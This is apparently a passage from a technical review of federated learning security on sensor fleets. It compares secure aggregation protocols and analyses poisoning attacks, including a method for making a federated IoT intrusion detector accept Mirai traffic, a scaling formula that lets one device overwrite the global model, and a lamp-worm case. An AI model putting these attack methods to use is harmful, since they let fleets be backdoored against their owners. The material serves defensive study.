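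The much larger drawback is the loss of accuracy. For ε close to 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula sets σ at about 9.7 times C. Across 1,000 weights, the noise is then about 300 times as long as the longest allowed update. Averaging over 20 devices reduces this to about 70 times. The fleet would need roughly 94,000 devices to make the noise in the average as short as the longest allowed update.

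Experiments show the same problem at weaker privacy settings:

- You and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy fell in the worst case by 52% at ε = 1, 27% at ε = 5 and 24% at ε = 10.
- *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a multi-cluster system for agriculture. On one task, federated learning scored about 0.85 out of 1 without noise but only 0.55 with local noise at ε = 100. The worst site training alone scored 0.58, so joining the federation with local noise was worse than not joining at all.
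- Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, added noise during ordinary training instead of to federated updates. On a sensor time series, accuracy fell by up to 35% for a larger network and by less than 18% for a smaller one.

An ε of 100 gives almost no formal guarantee, since it allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Even ε = 10 may not stop a dishonest server. You et al. added a structure to the global model that concentrates the main subject of a photograph in a few gradients and measures the noise so that the server can filter it out. The server recovered recognisable subjects at ε = 10. Firmware with fixed layers would block this particular attack.

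Adding the noise on the server reduces accuracy less than adding it on each device. In the agricultural system, this raised the score to 0.71, which matched the best score from a site training alone. Noise added on the server protects the data from anyone who sees the global model, but the server still receives every update without noise. If the server could see only the sum of the updates, each device could add a small share of the noise, and the total noise could be about as small as when the server adds it.

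## MicroSecAgg and hiding single updates from the server

Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any single one. Federated averaging needs only the sum, so the protocol doesn't make the global model less accurate.

Sharing the privacy noise among the devices also reduces the noise in the average. With 20 devices, 1,000 weights and ε = 1, it falls from about 70 times the length of the longest allowed update to about 15 times. That is still far too much, but about 300 devices could bring it down to the length of one such update, compared with 94,000 without sharing.

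*MicroSecAgg* (Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol designed to make secure aggregation more efficient when the same devices train together over many rounds. The protocol builds on pairwise masking, an older method.

### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three devices hold updates of 5, 7 and 2, and the server should learn only their sum, 14. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 99. Each pair of devices shares a secret random number, called a mask: 30 for devices 1 and 2, 11 for devices 1 and 3, and 48 for devices 2 and 3. In each pair, the first device adds the mask to its update and the second subtracts it from its own.

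| Device | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 30 + 11 | 46 |
| 2 | 7 | − 30 + 48 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | − 11 − 48 | 43 |

The server adds 46, 25 and 43 to get 114, which is 14 modulo 100, and the masks cancel out in the sum. The server learns nothing about device 1 from 46 alone, because any update from 0 to 99 could have produced it with a suitable mask. If device 2 sends the server its masks, the mask of 11 that devices 1 and 3 share still protects them both, so at least two devices must keep the mask they share secret.

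The masks are never sent by radio. Each pair of devices runs a Diffie–Hellman exchange once, with the server relaying the public keys, and then uses a cipher to expand the shared key into one mask per weight. The devices need certificates from an authority that the server's operator does not control. Otherwise the operator could substitute its own public keys, or invent 19 devices and subtract their known updates from the sum.

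A microcontroller can easily do this work. In a fleet of 20, each device stores 19 keys, or 608 bytes. For 1,000 weights it generates about 38 kB of masks a round, which would take an ESP32 about 5 ms at the speed Tursynbek and colleagues measured for SPECK. The device can add the masks to the update piece by piece, so masking needs almost no extra memory. Even if each key exchange used as much energy as a complete EDHOC handshake, all 19 would use at most 1.6 joules, about as much as sending one LoRa packet at SF9.

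The masked update is also small. If every device counts equally, the sum of 20 eight-bit weights fits in 13 bits, so 1,000 masked weights take 1,625 bytes, less than the 2,032-byte update in half precision. Each weight needs 21 bits if the devices first multiply their weights by sample counts of up to 300.

However, masking restricts compression. All devices must quantise to the same range, because the server cannot rescale updates it cannot read. Sparsification works only if all devices send the same positions, and lossless compression achieves nothing because masked values look random. Bandaru and colleagues' reduction from 8,420 kB to 5 kB would mostly disappear, because each device chose its own largest changes.

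### When a device drops out

If device 3 fails to send its number, the server has only 46 and 25, which add up to 71, although the two updates add up to 12. The extra 59 comes from the masks 11 and 48, which device 3's number would have cancelled.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this in 2017 with secret sharing, a method invented by Adi Shamir. Suppose device 3's secret is the number 59. Before the round, it picks a straight line that equals 59 at x = 0, such as 59 + 20x. It gives device 1 the line's value at x = 1, which is 79, and device 2 the value at x = 2, which is 99. Two points determine a line, so the two devices can recover 59 as 2 × 79 − 99. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could have any value at x = 0. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, and they share the short key used to generate the masks instead of the masks themselves. With more devices,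 a curve of higher degree lets the designer choose how many of them are needed to recover the secret.

This repair lets a dishonest server learn a single device's update. The server could receive 43 from device 3, report the device as missing, and collect the shares. It would then recover device 3's update by computing 43 + 59 = 102, which is 2 modulo 100. The same thing could happen by accident over LoRa if a packet arrived late.

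Each device therefore adds a second, personal mask and shares that secret too. The other devices reveal the personal mask of a device that took part, or the pairwise masks of a device that is missing. The devices sign a common list of who took part, so that the server cannot obtain both kinds of mask for the same device.

Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues count five exchanges with the server in each round of this protocol. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, count eight rounds, apparently because they count each direction separately. With 20 devices and 1,000 weights, each device uploads about 4 kB: 1.6 kB of masked weights, 1.7 kB of encrypted shares for the other devices, and the remainder for keys, signatures and shares revealed at the end.

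At SF7 and a 1% duty cycle, that upload takes about 12 minutes. The downlink is a larger problem because the gateway has to deliver a different set of shares to every device. This takes about 1.6 hours, and the devices cannot send their masked updates before then.

This overhead grows with the number of devices. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces it by having each device share masks with only some of the others. The server also has more work as devices are added, because it may have to rebuild a separate mask for every partner of a missing device, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains. An ordinary server can easily do this for a few dozen sensors.

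### One set-up for every round

In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, devices need new masks each round because recovery reveals the old ones. MicroSecAgg shares the masks once and reuses them. In its basic version, each device picks a single random mask r and sends an encrypted share of it to every other device.

Simply adding the same r in every round would be unsafe. The server learns the sum of the masks each time, so if one device misses a round, the server can subtract that round's sum from another's and obtain the absent device's mask. Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues describe this danger themselves. Their answer is to put the masked values in an exponent:

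1. Everyone computes H(k), a random-looking element of a mathematical group, from the round number k.
2. Device i adds its mask to its update xᵢ and sends H(k) raised to the power xᵢ + rᵢ.
3. The server lists the devices that it heard from, and the devices sign the list.
4. Each device adds up the mask shares it holds for the listed devices and sends H(k) raised to that total.
5. The server combines these values into H(k) raised to the sum of the masks, and divides it out. What remains is H(k) raised to the sum of the updates.

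Finding the exponent of such a power is called taking a discrete logarithm. It is infeasible when the exponent is a huge random number, so the masks stay secret. The sum of the updates is small enough for the server to find by trying every possible value. This search took 1.14 seconds on a cloud server for a 20-bit range. Sums of 20 eight-bit weights fit in 13 bits, so the search should take about 9 ms per weight.

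A second version divides a large fleet into groups, and each device exchanges shares only within its group or with neighbouring groups. A third version uses a special kind of mathematical group in which the final logarithm is easy to compute. All three versions need three exchanges per training round after set-up, and all compute the sum exactly. A simple classifier trained on census data reached 81% accuracy with or without the protocol.

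MicroSecAgg is a poor fit for microcontrollers that use LoRa because each device must upload a group element for every weight in both step 2 and step 4. Even on an elliptic curve, which gives the most compact elements in common use, each element takes about 32 bytes, so 1,000 weights require about 64 kB of uploads per round. The published basic version instead uses numbers modulo a large prime, which normally take at least 256 bytes each.

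Sending 64 kB takes three hours at SF7 and four days at SF12. Computation is less of an obstacle. If one exponentiation takes about as long as checking an ECDSA signature, which takes 20 ms on a Cortex-M4, the 2,000 exponentiations take about 40 seconds.

The published comparisons favour MicroSecAgg because they use many devices and few weights. With 500 devices, each device sent about 1,000 times less data than in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, but the protocols were adding short vectors. A comparison with another protocol, Flamingo, used at most 100 values per device. For 20 sensors with 1,000 weights, the Bonawitz protocol's 4 kB upload is about 16 times smaller than MicroSecAgg's. Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues simulated all the devices on a cloud machine with 32 GB of memory, and left out the steps that protect against a server that breaks the protocol's rules.

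Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) adopted the reusable set-up in LERNA, which needs two exchanges per round when everyone follows the protocol.

### What two rounds can reveal

*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) argues that MicroSecAgg's constant masks expose how a device's update changes between rounds.

Reusing plain masks lets the server see how a device's update changes. In the three-device example, device 1's two masks add up to 41, and it sends 5 + 41 = 46. If its next update is 9 and it uses the same masks, it sends 50, and the server subtracts 46 to learn that the update rose by 4. With one difference for every weight, the server could try to work out the training data. If it ever learns one of the device's updates exactly, it can calculate all the others sent with those masks.

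MicroSecAgg sends H(1) raised to the power 46 and H(2) raised to the power 50, rather than 46 and 50 themselves, and it uses enormous random numbers in place of 41. To subtract the exponents, the attacker must first compute two discrete logarithms. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with enough computing power to do this, but MicroSecAgg's security depends on this being infeasible. An attacker who could do it could also break ordinary Diffie–Hellman in the same group. The criticism by Zhang and colleagues is correct for constant masks sent in the open, but they report no experiment and have not shown that it breaks MicroSecAgg as published.

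The example is still a useful warning to anyone adapting the protocol to a small chip. Exponentiation accounts for most of the computation, so a developer may be tempted to remove it and keep the reusable masks. The resulting protocol would have the same flaw as the example.

The repair that Zhang and colleagues recommend is to compute new masks from a permanent shared key and the round number. No new key exchange is necessary. Suppose this gives masks of 72, 5 and 90 in round 2, and the updates are 9, 6 and 3:

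| Device | Round 1 | Round 2 | Difference the server sees | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 86 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 99 | 99 (−1) |
| 3 | 43 | 8 | 65 | 1 |

The round 2 numbers add up to 118, or 18 modulo 100, which is the correct sum. The differences for devices 1 and 3 no longer match the real changes. Device 2's difference still does, but only because its masks happen to add up to 18 in both rounds. With numbers of realistic size, such a coincidence is extremely unlikely, and the server could not recognise it.

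The repair fails if a device masks two different updates under the same round number. This could happen after a reboot, or because a dishonest server claims that a round failed and asks for it again. Before it transmits, each device should therefore store the last round number it used, and never mask a second update under that number.

The masks should also depend on a hash of the global model. Otherwise, a dishonest server could send one device a normal model and all the others a model whose neurons never activate. The other updates would be zero, so the sum would equal that one device's update. If the masks depend on the hash, devices that receive different models compute masks that do not cancel, and the masked update does not get any larger. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou use a similar safeguard by tying their encrypted messages to the current model and round.

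Zhang and colleagues also criticise MicroSecAgg for sending masked updates without authentication. But the protocol assumes a private, authenticated channel to the server, which EDHOC with OSCORE or DTLS would provide.

### One transmission per round

A duty-cycled radio works best when each device transmits once and can then sleep. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) describes Hyb-Agg, a protocol designed to allow this. It combines pairwise masks with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

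Each device encrypts its update under its own key and computes a decryption share, a value that would decrypt that update. It adds its pairwise masks to the share, then sends the encrypted update and the masked share to the server. When the server adds up the encrypted updates and the masked shares from all devices, the masks cancel and the combined shares decrypt only the total.

Emmaka and Tran simulated 50 devices, each with 8,192 values, on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB of memory. The work took an average of 432 ms per device, and each device uploaded 787 KB. They describe this as a twelvefold expansion, which is relative to 8-byte numbers, but the upload is 96 times larger than it would be with 8-bit weights.

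A smaller model would hardly help, because the expansion doubles to 24 times at about 4,095 values and the upload stays at 787 KB. This is probably the smallest message the encryption settings allow, so a model with 1,000 weights would need one that large too. Sending it would take 36 hours at SF7 and about 50 days at SF12. At SF9, on the LoRa board measured earlier, two AA cells would power fewer than five uploads.

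The message would not fit in 256 KB of RAM either. Its size matches two lists of 16,384 coefficients at 24 bytes each. A program could process a third of each coefficient at a time, but a list of those thirds still takes 131 KB, and the calculation needs several such lists.

It is also unclear what the encryption adds. The server can add the two parts of any device's message, which cancels the encryption apart from a little noise and leaves the update plus its pairwise masks. Ordinary masking would send that sum in a far smaller message. The masks therefore provide all the protection from the server. The printed formula for the masks does not include the training round, so a program that followed it literally would reuse them and expose the difference between a device's updates in two rounds.

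Hyb-Agg does not handle missing devices, although Emmaka and Tran suggest adding secret sharing to do so. If each of 20 devices has a 99% chance of delivering its update, all 20 updates arrive in only 82% of rounds. With 50 devices, this drops to 61%.

### Letting helpers remove the masks

Other one-transmission protocols rely on a committee to remove the masks. *LISA* (van Kempen, Li and colleagues, 2023) chooses some of the devices at random as committee members. Every device masks its update with secrets it shares with each member, and each member later sends the server the total of its masks. The server cannot read any individual update as long as at least one member is honest. Most devices send about as much data as they would without protection. Van Kempen and colleagues tested LISA in simulations.

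Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's protocol chooses a new committee each round and works as long as fewer than a third of the members are missing or dishonest. The server needed 0.31 seconds of computation for 1,000 devices. *DisAgg* criticises the protocol for its heavy cryptography and has the committee add up the updates itself.

Google's *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) lets devices send their single message at any time, without waiting for one another. This suits LoRa, where a 1% duty cycle already spreads uploads over minutes or hours.

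A permanent, mains-powered helper run by a different organisation from the server could simplify these designs for a sensor fleet. A farm cooperative might run the server, for example, and the irrigation supplier the helper. Each device shares one key with the helper and computes its mask from that key and the round number. The server tells the helper which devices' updates arrived, and the helper returns the sum of only those devices' masks, so missing devices cause no trouble.

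The helper must answer only once per round, and only for a list with a minimum number of devices. If it answered for 20 devices and then for 19 of them, the server could subtract one result from the other and read the update of the device left out. The main weakness is that the helper and the server can read every device's update if they work together. Using several helpers reduces this risk, but the round then fails if any of them is offline.

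The table compares the options for 20 devices training a model with 1,000 eight-bit weights. The upload sizes are estimates, except Hyb-Agg's, which was measured for a larger model.

| Protocol | Exchanges per round | Upload per device | SF7 time at 1% | If a device is missing | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | 5 | 4 kB | 12 min, plus 1.6 h for the gateway | Server recovers the sum | Simulation on a cloud server |
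| MicroSecAgg | 3 | 64 kB | 3 h | Server recovers the sum | Simulation on a cloud server |
| Hyb-Agg | 1 | 787 KB | 36 h | Round fails | Raspberry Pi 4 |
| Permanent helper | 1 | 1.6 kB | 4.6 min | Server recovers the sum | Calculation only |

A permanent helper suits a duty-cycled radio best and needs little memory on the device. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol would also fit in 256 KB and is practical over Wi-Fi, where its extra exchanges take seconds. MicroSecAgg is attractive only for fleets of hundreds of devices that share very few numbers.

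### The server cannot inspect what it cannot see

Secure aggregation also hides harmful updates. If an attacker captures device 3 and sends an update of 52 instead of 2, the server receives a masked value of 93 instead of 43. Both values look random, so the server cannot identify 93 as harmful. The sum rises from 14 to 64, but the server cannot determine which device caused the increase.

The usual defences compare single updates and reject or limit the unusual ones, but here the server cannot see single updates. It also cannot check the sample counts if the devices include them in the masked values. *Aion*, by Liu, Jia and colleagues, lists incorrect results under poisoning among the problems of existing masking protocols. In MicroSecAgg, a single device can block the result by sending a random exponent, because the server searches only the range where an honest sum would lie.

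A device can attach a zero-knowledge proof that every weight in its update is within an allowed range, which the server can check without seeing the weights. *Armadillo* (2025) uses such proofs in a three-round protocol that removes the effect of malicious devices. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou propose proofs that leave most of the checking to the server.

Creating the proof is the hard part for a microcontroller. A proof for 1,000 eight-bit weights is only about 1.1 kB with Bulletproofs, a widely used type. But to create it, a straightforward program stores two lists of 8,192 numbers at 32 bytes each, or 524 kB in total. It also needs at least one elliptic-curve multiplication per bit. At 20 ms each, these multiplications take almost three minutes.

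Splitting the weights into ten blocks reduces the lists to 66 KB but increases the proofs to 9.3 kB. The standard method also sends a commitment for each weight, a 32-byte value that fixes the weight without revealing it. These commitments add 32 kB unless the protocol can pack many weights into one. Such proofs are conceivable over Wi-Fi but too large for LoRa.

The server could divide 20 devices into four groups of five and recover only each group's sum. It would then compare the four averages and discard any that looks wrong. This adds no work for the devices, and with pairwise masks each device needs four keys instead of 19.

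Averaging over five devices makes detection less reliable because it makes the attacker's deviation five times smaller but the normal variation only about 2.2 times smaller. When the server rejects a group, it also loses four honest updates, perhaps including the one from the only board in sandy soil.

Grouping also weakens privacy, because each update is now summed with only four others instead of 19. Changing the groups every round makes this worse. If the updates barely change between rounds, the server could solve for all 20 after about seven rounds. The first round gives it four equations, and each later round adds only three, because the four sums always add up to the same total. Fixed groups avoid this, but then one attacker can keep the same four honest devices out of the model permanently. The grouped version of MicroSecAgg adds another mask to hide the group sums, so inspecting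 them would require leaving that mask out.

**Trusted hardware.** Some server processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave decrypts and inspects each update, and releases only the sum. The devices send ordinary encrypted updates of the usual size. Before sharing a key with the enclave, each device has to check cryptographic evidence that the enclave is running the right program, though it need not repeat this every round. Security then depends on the chip maker and on the enclave resisting an operator with physical access to the server.

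The isolation can also be on the device: on a chip with TrustZone-M, the small trusted program could hold the masking keys and refuse to mask any update that is too large. Checking 1,000 weights takes less than a millisecond and adds nothing to the message. Malware in the main program could not bypass the check, because it could not produce a valid mask by itself, but someone who extracts the keys from a captured board could.

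A size limit also restricts only how far one device can move the average in each round. A captured device can still send a harmful update just within the limit every round.

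## Poisoning a shared intrusion detector for IoT devices

A size limit cannot catch an update that a device has computed correctly from corrupted data. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that watches the network traffic of household devices, such as cameras and smart plugs, to find the ones that malware has taken over. Two years later, three of the same researchers helped to show how an attacker could use such updates to make the system accept malware.

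None of DÏoT's training ran on microcontrollers. Each home's security gateway is a Wi-Fi router that trains on traffic from the home's devices and sends updates to the server, unlike a LoRaWAN gateway, which only relays messages. In tests, training one model on a week of traffic took 71 minutes on a laptop and 26 minutes on a desktop PC. The network's three recurrent layers have at least 246,000 weights, or nearly 1 MB, which is too much for most microcontrollers to train. The attack still matters for microcontrollers because it depends on who can influence the training data, not on which chip does the training.

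### What DÏoT learns

DÏoT has a separate model for each type of device. A smart plug does only a few things, so its normal traffic is repetitive and easy to learn. The gateway checks that traffic in four steps:

1. It turns each packet into a symbol that stands for a combination of seven properties, including direction, length, protocol and the time since the previous packet.
2. The model estimates how likely each symbol is, given the 20 before it.
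3. The gateway marks a packet as anomalous if its estimated probability is below 1%.
4. It raises an alarm if more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

Nobody has to label the training data. The gateway assumes that traffic which raised no alarm is normal, and trains on it.

Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues infected five devices with Mirai, malware that hijacks poorly protected devices and uses them to flood other computers with traffic. Their intrusion detector, DÏoT, detected 95.6% of the attack windows, after 257 milliseconds on average, and raised no false alarms in a week-long test with 14 devices in real homes. Its detection rate was lowest, at a third, when Mirai was only waiting for commands.

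The team warned that an attacker might poison the model during retraining. They assumed the gateways were secure, although they noted that a malicious owner could tamper with one. The later attack works even if every gateway is secure.

### Teaching the detector to accept malware

In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker controls household devices in several homes. Each device mixes a little malicious traffic into its normal traffic, ideally when it is busy. The malicious packets are too few to raise an alarm, so the home's gateway keeps them as training data. The gateway's next update shifts the model slightly towards treating such packets as normal, and the server averages that change into the global model. Once the global model accepts the malicious traffic as normal, the attacker can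 send it openly against every home that has the same type of device.

The attacker controls the ratio of malicious to normal traffic. The team gradually increased this ratio in 7,688 windows of traffic from five device types, and DÏoT appears to have raised the alarm at an average of 36.7%, though the sentence giving this figure is garbled. That is about 27 malicious packets in every 100, well short of the half that should trigger an alarm. DÏoT probably raised the alarm early because a malicious packet also makes the normal packets after it look improbable. In one of DÏoT's own examples, the estimated probability of a normal packet fell below one in a million because two malicious packets came before it.

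The main experiment simulated 100 gateways on a server with four graphics cards, using weather station traffic and real Mirai traffic. Each gateway had about 3,000 packets. The team also tried two defences. The first sorts the updates into two groups and discards the smaller group. The second shrinks large updates and adds noise to the average.

| Poisoned gateways | Malicious-to-normal ratio | Defence | Malicious traffic accepted |
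|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 35% | None | 100% |
| 25 of 100 | 20% | Discard the smaller group | 100% after 3 rounds |
| 25 of 100 | 30% | Discard the smaller group | Attack filtered out |
| 25 of 100 | 20% | Shrink updates and add noise | 100% after 4 rounds |

Without a defense, the model still classified all normal traffic correctly. The heaviest noise lowered accuracy on normal traffic to 94.2% and did not stop the attack. The attack did not fully succeed when it reached 5% of the gateways or fewer.

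A 20% ratio means 600 malicious packets per gateway. A Mirai-infected device flooding a target sends that many in less than half a second. The attacker only has to spread them out, at about 42 per window.

A rough calculation suggests why averaging does not dilute the attack. At a ratio of 20%, one packet in six from a poisoned gateway is malicious. If the attacker poisons a fifth of the gateways, malicious packets make up 3.3% of all the training data, which is above the 1% estimated probability at which DÏoT accepts a packet. If the attacker poisons only a twentieth, the share is 0.8%, just below that threshold. This is only a guide, because the model estimates probabilities from packet sequences, not overall frequencies. But honest gateways have almost no traffic of this kind, so their updates do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

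### Corrupting the data or the update

The attack on DÏoT is **data poisoning**, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and the device then runs the training correctly on that data. Watering the soil around a moisture sensor would also be data poisoning. In **model poisoning**, the attacker alters the update directly, which usually requires control of the device's software or its secret key.

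Data poisoning is easier to carry out but limits what the attacker can send. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no data can make it 50, though an attacker who writes the update directly can send that value.

Some attacks plant a **backdoor**, which makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen. These inputs may contain an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image, or share a natural property, such as being cars with stripes. The backdoor in DÏoT needs no added trigger because the chosen input is Mirai's own traffic, which the model accepts.

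Other attackers want the model to be **less accurate on everything**, perhaps to damage a competitor's service. A basic method is label flipping, in which the attacker replaces the correct answers (labels) in the training data with wrong ones. With four classes numbered 0 to 3, for example, class 0 becomes 3 and class 1 becomes 2. Label flipping would not work on DÏoT because it trains without labels.

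Either method can serve either purpose:

| | Backdoor | Lower accuracy on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An infected camera slips malicious packets into normal traffic | Someone swaps the "dry" and "wet" labels on soil records |
| Model poisoning | A captured board sends weights trained to ignore one kind of attack | A captured board sends its update with the sign reversed and enlarged |

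### How one device can outvote nine

DÏoT combines models with the same weighted average as FedAvg. In terms of updates, where uᵢ is the difference between device i's new weights and the old global model, the formula is:

**G_new = G_old + Σᵢ (sᵢ / s) · uᵢ**

Here sᵢ is the number of samples that device i used and s is the total. Suppose an attacker wants the new global model to be a particular model X. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they tend to late in training, the attacker sends:

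**u_attacker = (s / s_attacker) · (X − G_old)**

The server multiplies this update by s_attacker / s, which cancels the scaling and leaves G_new = X. If n devices hold equal amounts of data, the scaling factor is n, or n/η if the server also multiplies the average by a step size η. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this kind of scaling in a backdoor attack in 2018.

The effect is visible with ten devices and a single weight. Nine devices send an update of 0.1 and the attacker sends −2:

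**(9 × 0.1 − 2) / 10 = −0.11**

The weight decreases, although nine of the ten devices sent updates to increase it. If the attacker had sent only −0.1, the average would have been 0.08 and training would have continued in the right direction. To produce any other average v, the attacker sends 10v − 0.9.

An inflated sample count lets the attacker send a less conspicuous update. If the nine honest devices have 100 samples each and the attacker claims 900, an update of −0.32 is enough to produce −0.11. The server can prevent this by capping the number of samples it credits to any device. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each device's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning, which often relies on large amounts of bad data.

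With sample counts capped and every update limited to between -0.2 and 0.2, one attacker could lower the average only to 0.07. Four of the ten devices would have to be malicious to make it negative. The shared model's resistance to poisoning then depends on how many devices an attacker can control.

### Phone fleets and sensor fleets

Before 2021, researchers studying attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices, and those studying defences assumed up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that these shares are unrealistic for large phone services. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

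They estimate that to break into phones, an attacker must pay about $25 per phone, rent a large botnet, or build a new botnet through a flaw in a popular app. The attacker must then avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone with these skills could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware. The team therefore considers 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, while a quarter of the phones would cost more than $6 billion.

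The team simulated fleets of 1,000 to 34,000 devices, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. These are the accuracies with plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

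Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust on this evidence. That seems generous, since one malicious device in 10,000 lowered the handwriting model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Their results for robust aggregation rules are more convincing, because these rules usually kept the drop below one percentage point even when 1% of the devices were malicious.

These reassuring results apply less well to DÏoT because the experiments measured attacks that lower overall accuracy, while DÏoT's attackers planted a backdoor. The simulated attack on DÏoT also affected 20% or 25% of the gateways, far above the 0.1% limit.

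Such percentages are almost meaningless for a small sensor fleet. One captured board is 14% of the seven-board irrigation system and 5% of a fleet of 20. Even in a fleet of 300, it is 0.33%, or 33 times the limit that the team considers realistic for model poisoning. A fleet would need at least 10,000 boards for one captured board to stay within that limit.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning did not work in groups of up to 100 participants, even against plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because the participants are banks or hospitals, with contracts and professionally maintained software. A few dozen sensors in a field are also a small group, but they are far easier to break into than a bank.

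### One flaw can open every board

The boards in a sensor fleet usually share one design and one firmware image, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one board works on all of them. Most of the attacker's effort goes into finding the flaw, and compromising each extra board takes almost no further work.

Ronen, O’Flynn and colleagues, in *IoT Goes Nuclear*, showed how far this could go with Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate by a short-range radio system called ZigBee. They developed the two parts of a worm that could jump from lamp to lamp:

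- **A way to install software.** All lamps of the same model accepted firmware protected with the same AES key. The team worked out the key within days by measuring a lamp's power use, with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. The lamps they studied included ones with a 16 MHz Atmel microcontroller.
- **A way to reach other lamps.** A lamp should obey a reset command only from a transmitter a few centimetres away. A bug in the radio software allowed an ordinary transmitter to reset lamps from much farther off. In one test, a drone began resetting lamps in an office building from about 350 metres away.

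The team tested the two parts separately, on their own lamps, and never combined them into a working worm. Philips released an update in October 2016 that cut the takeover range to a metre or less.

A worm of this kind dies out if the devices are too far apart. The team estimated how many lamps it would need in a city of area A if each can infect others within a distance D:

**N = 1.128 · A / (π · (D/2)²)**

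For Paris, which covers 105 square kilometres, the estimate is about 15,000 lamps, assuming a range of 100 metres. The estimate is very sensitive to the range. Philips engineers told the team that the range could be below 30 metres in a dense city, while ZigBee's advertised outdoor range is 400 metres.

| Range | Devices needed per km² | Devices needed in an area the size of Paris |
|---|---|---|
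| 30 m | 1,600 | 168,000 |
| 100 m | 144 | 15,000 |
| 400 m | 9 | 940 |

In open farmland, nine boards per square kilometre might therefore be enough. The lamps did not train a shared model, but a worm that spread through a federated fleet could give the attacker control of most of the updates, and the honest ones would then be the outliers among those the server receives.

DÏoT is particularly vulnerable to poisoning because it trains a separate model for each type of device. Only homes with the weather station train its model, so a flaw in that product could give an attacker access to almost all of them.

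A mass infection could also look like a firmware update. If many gateways report the same anomaly at about the same time, DÏoT's server can cancel the alarms and retrain the model to accept the new behaviour. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues recognised this danger and suggested that a human expert confirm each cancellation, which looks essential for a fleet with identical firmware.

A separate key for each lamp would have stopped the worm, as Ronen and colleagues point out, and so would digitally signed firmware. Neither protects against a bug in the code that reads incoming data. In July 2026, the security company runZero disclosed such bugs in FatFs, a small library that lets devices read SD cards and USB drives. runZero's *Six FatFs bugs, one very large blast radius* (2026) lists ESP-IDF, STM32Cube and Zephyr among the affected software. ESP-IDF and STM32Cube are the chip makers' development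 kits for ESP32 and STM32 chips, which many of the federated experiments used.

The most serious bug occurs when a device opens a storage volume in the FAT32 format. A calculation overflows and can give a file a false size that the attacker chose. If other code uses that size without checking it, the code may write past the end of its memory buffer and let the attacker run a program. Microcontrollers often lack the memory protections that make such bugs harder to exploit on a PC.

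To exploit the flaws in the FatFs library, an attacker has to supply a crafted storage card or, in some products, a crafted update file, so the library is not a ready-made route for a radio worm. Boards that never use it are not affected. SC Media's *7 vulnerabilities found in widely used FatFs library* (2026) reported on 6 July that nobody had yet seen an attack, although example exploits were public. runZero later withdrew one of the seven findings. Repairs may be slow, because the library's maintainer never replied and each manufacturer has to correct its own copy. The disclosure timeline in runZero's *FatFS long filename overflow in downstream callers* (2026) includes three unanswered attempts by Japan's computer emergency team to contact the maintainer.

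Finding shared flaws has also become much easier. runZero's staff examined FatFs by hand in 2017 and found little of interest. In March 2026 they used an AI coding assistant with basic prompts and easily found the bugs they had missed. Flaws in networking code are more dangerous to a fleet because an attacker may be able to reach them remotely. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that the security company Forescout used AI to find 99 flaws in ten widely used networking libraries in 90 hours. Its researchers estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI.

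On 11 October 2026, attackers switched off the cooling in hundreds of supermarkets in France, reportedly through a flaw in one manufacturer's refrigeration controllers. Logan (2026) writes in *The Pain in the Cold Chain* that the manufacturer had already issued fixes, but that they had reportedly not reached the older units. The controllers were not training a shared model and may be more powerful than microcontrollers, but the attackers reached hundreds of sites at once, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 0.01%.

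### High accuracy with half the attacks missed

A poisoned detector can still have high accuracy. Most network traffic is normal, so a detector can be right nearly all the time while missing many attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, so it measures this failure directly.

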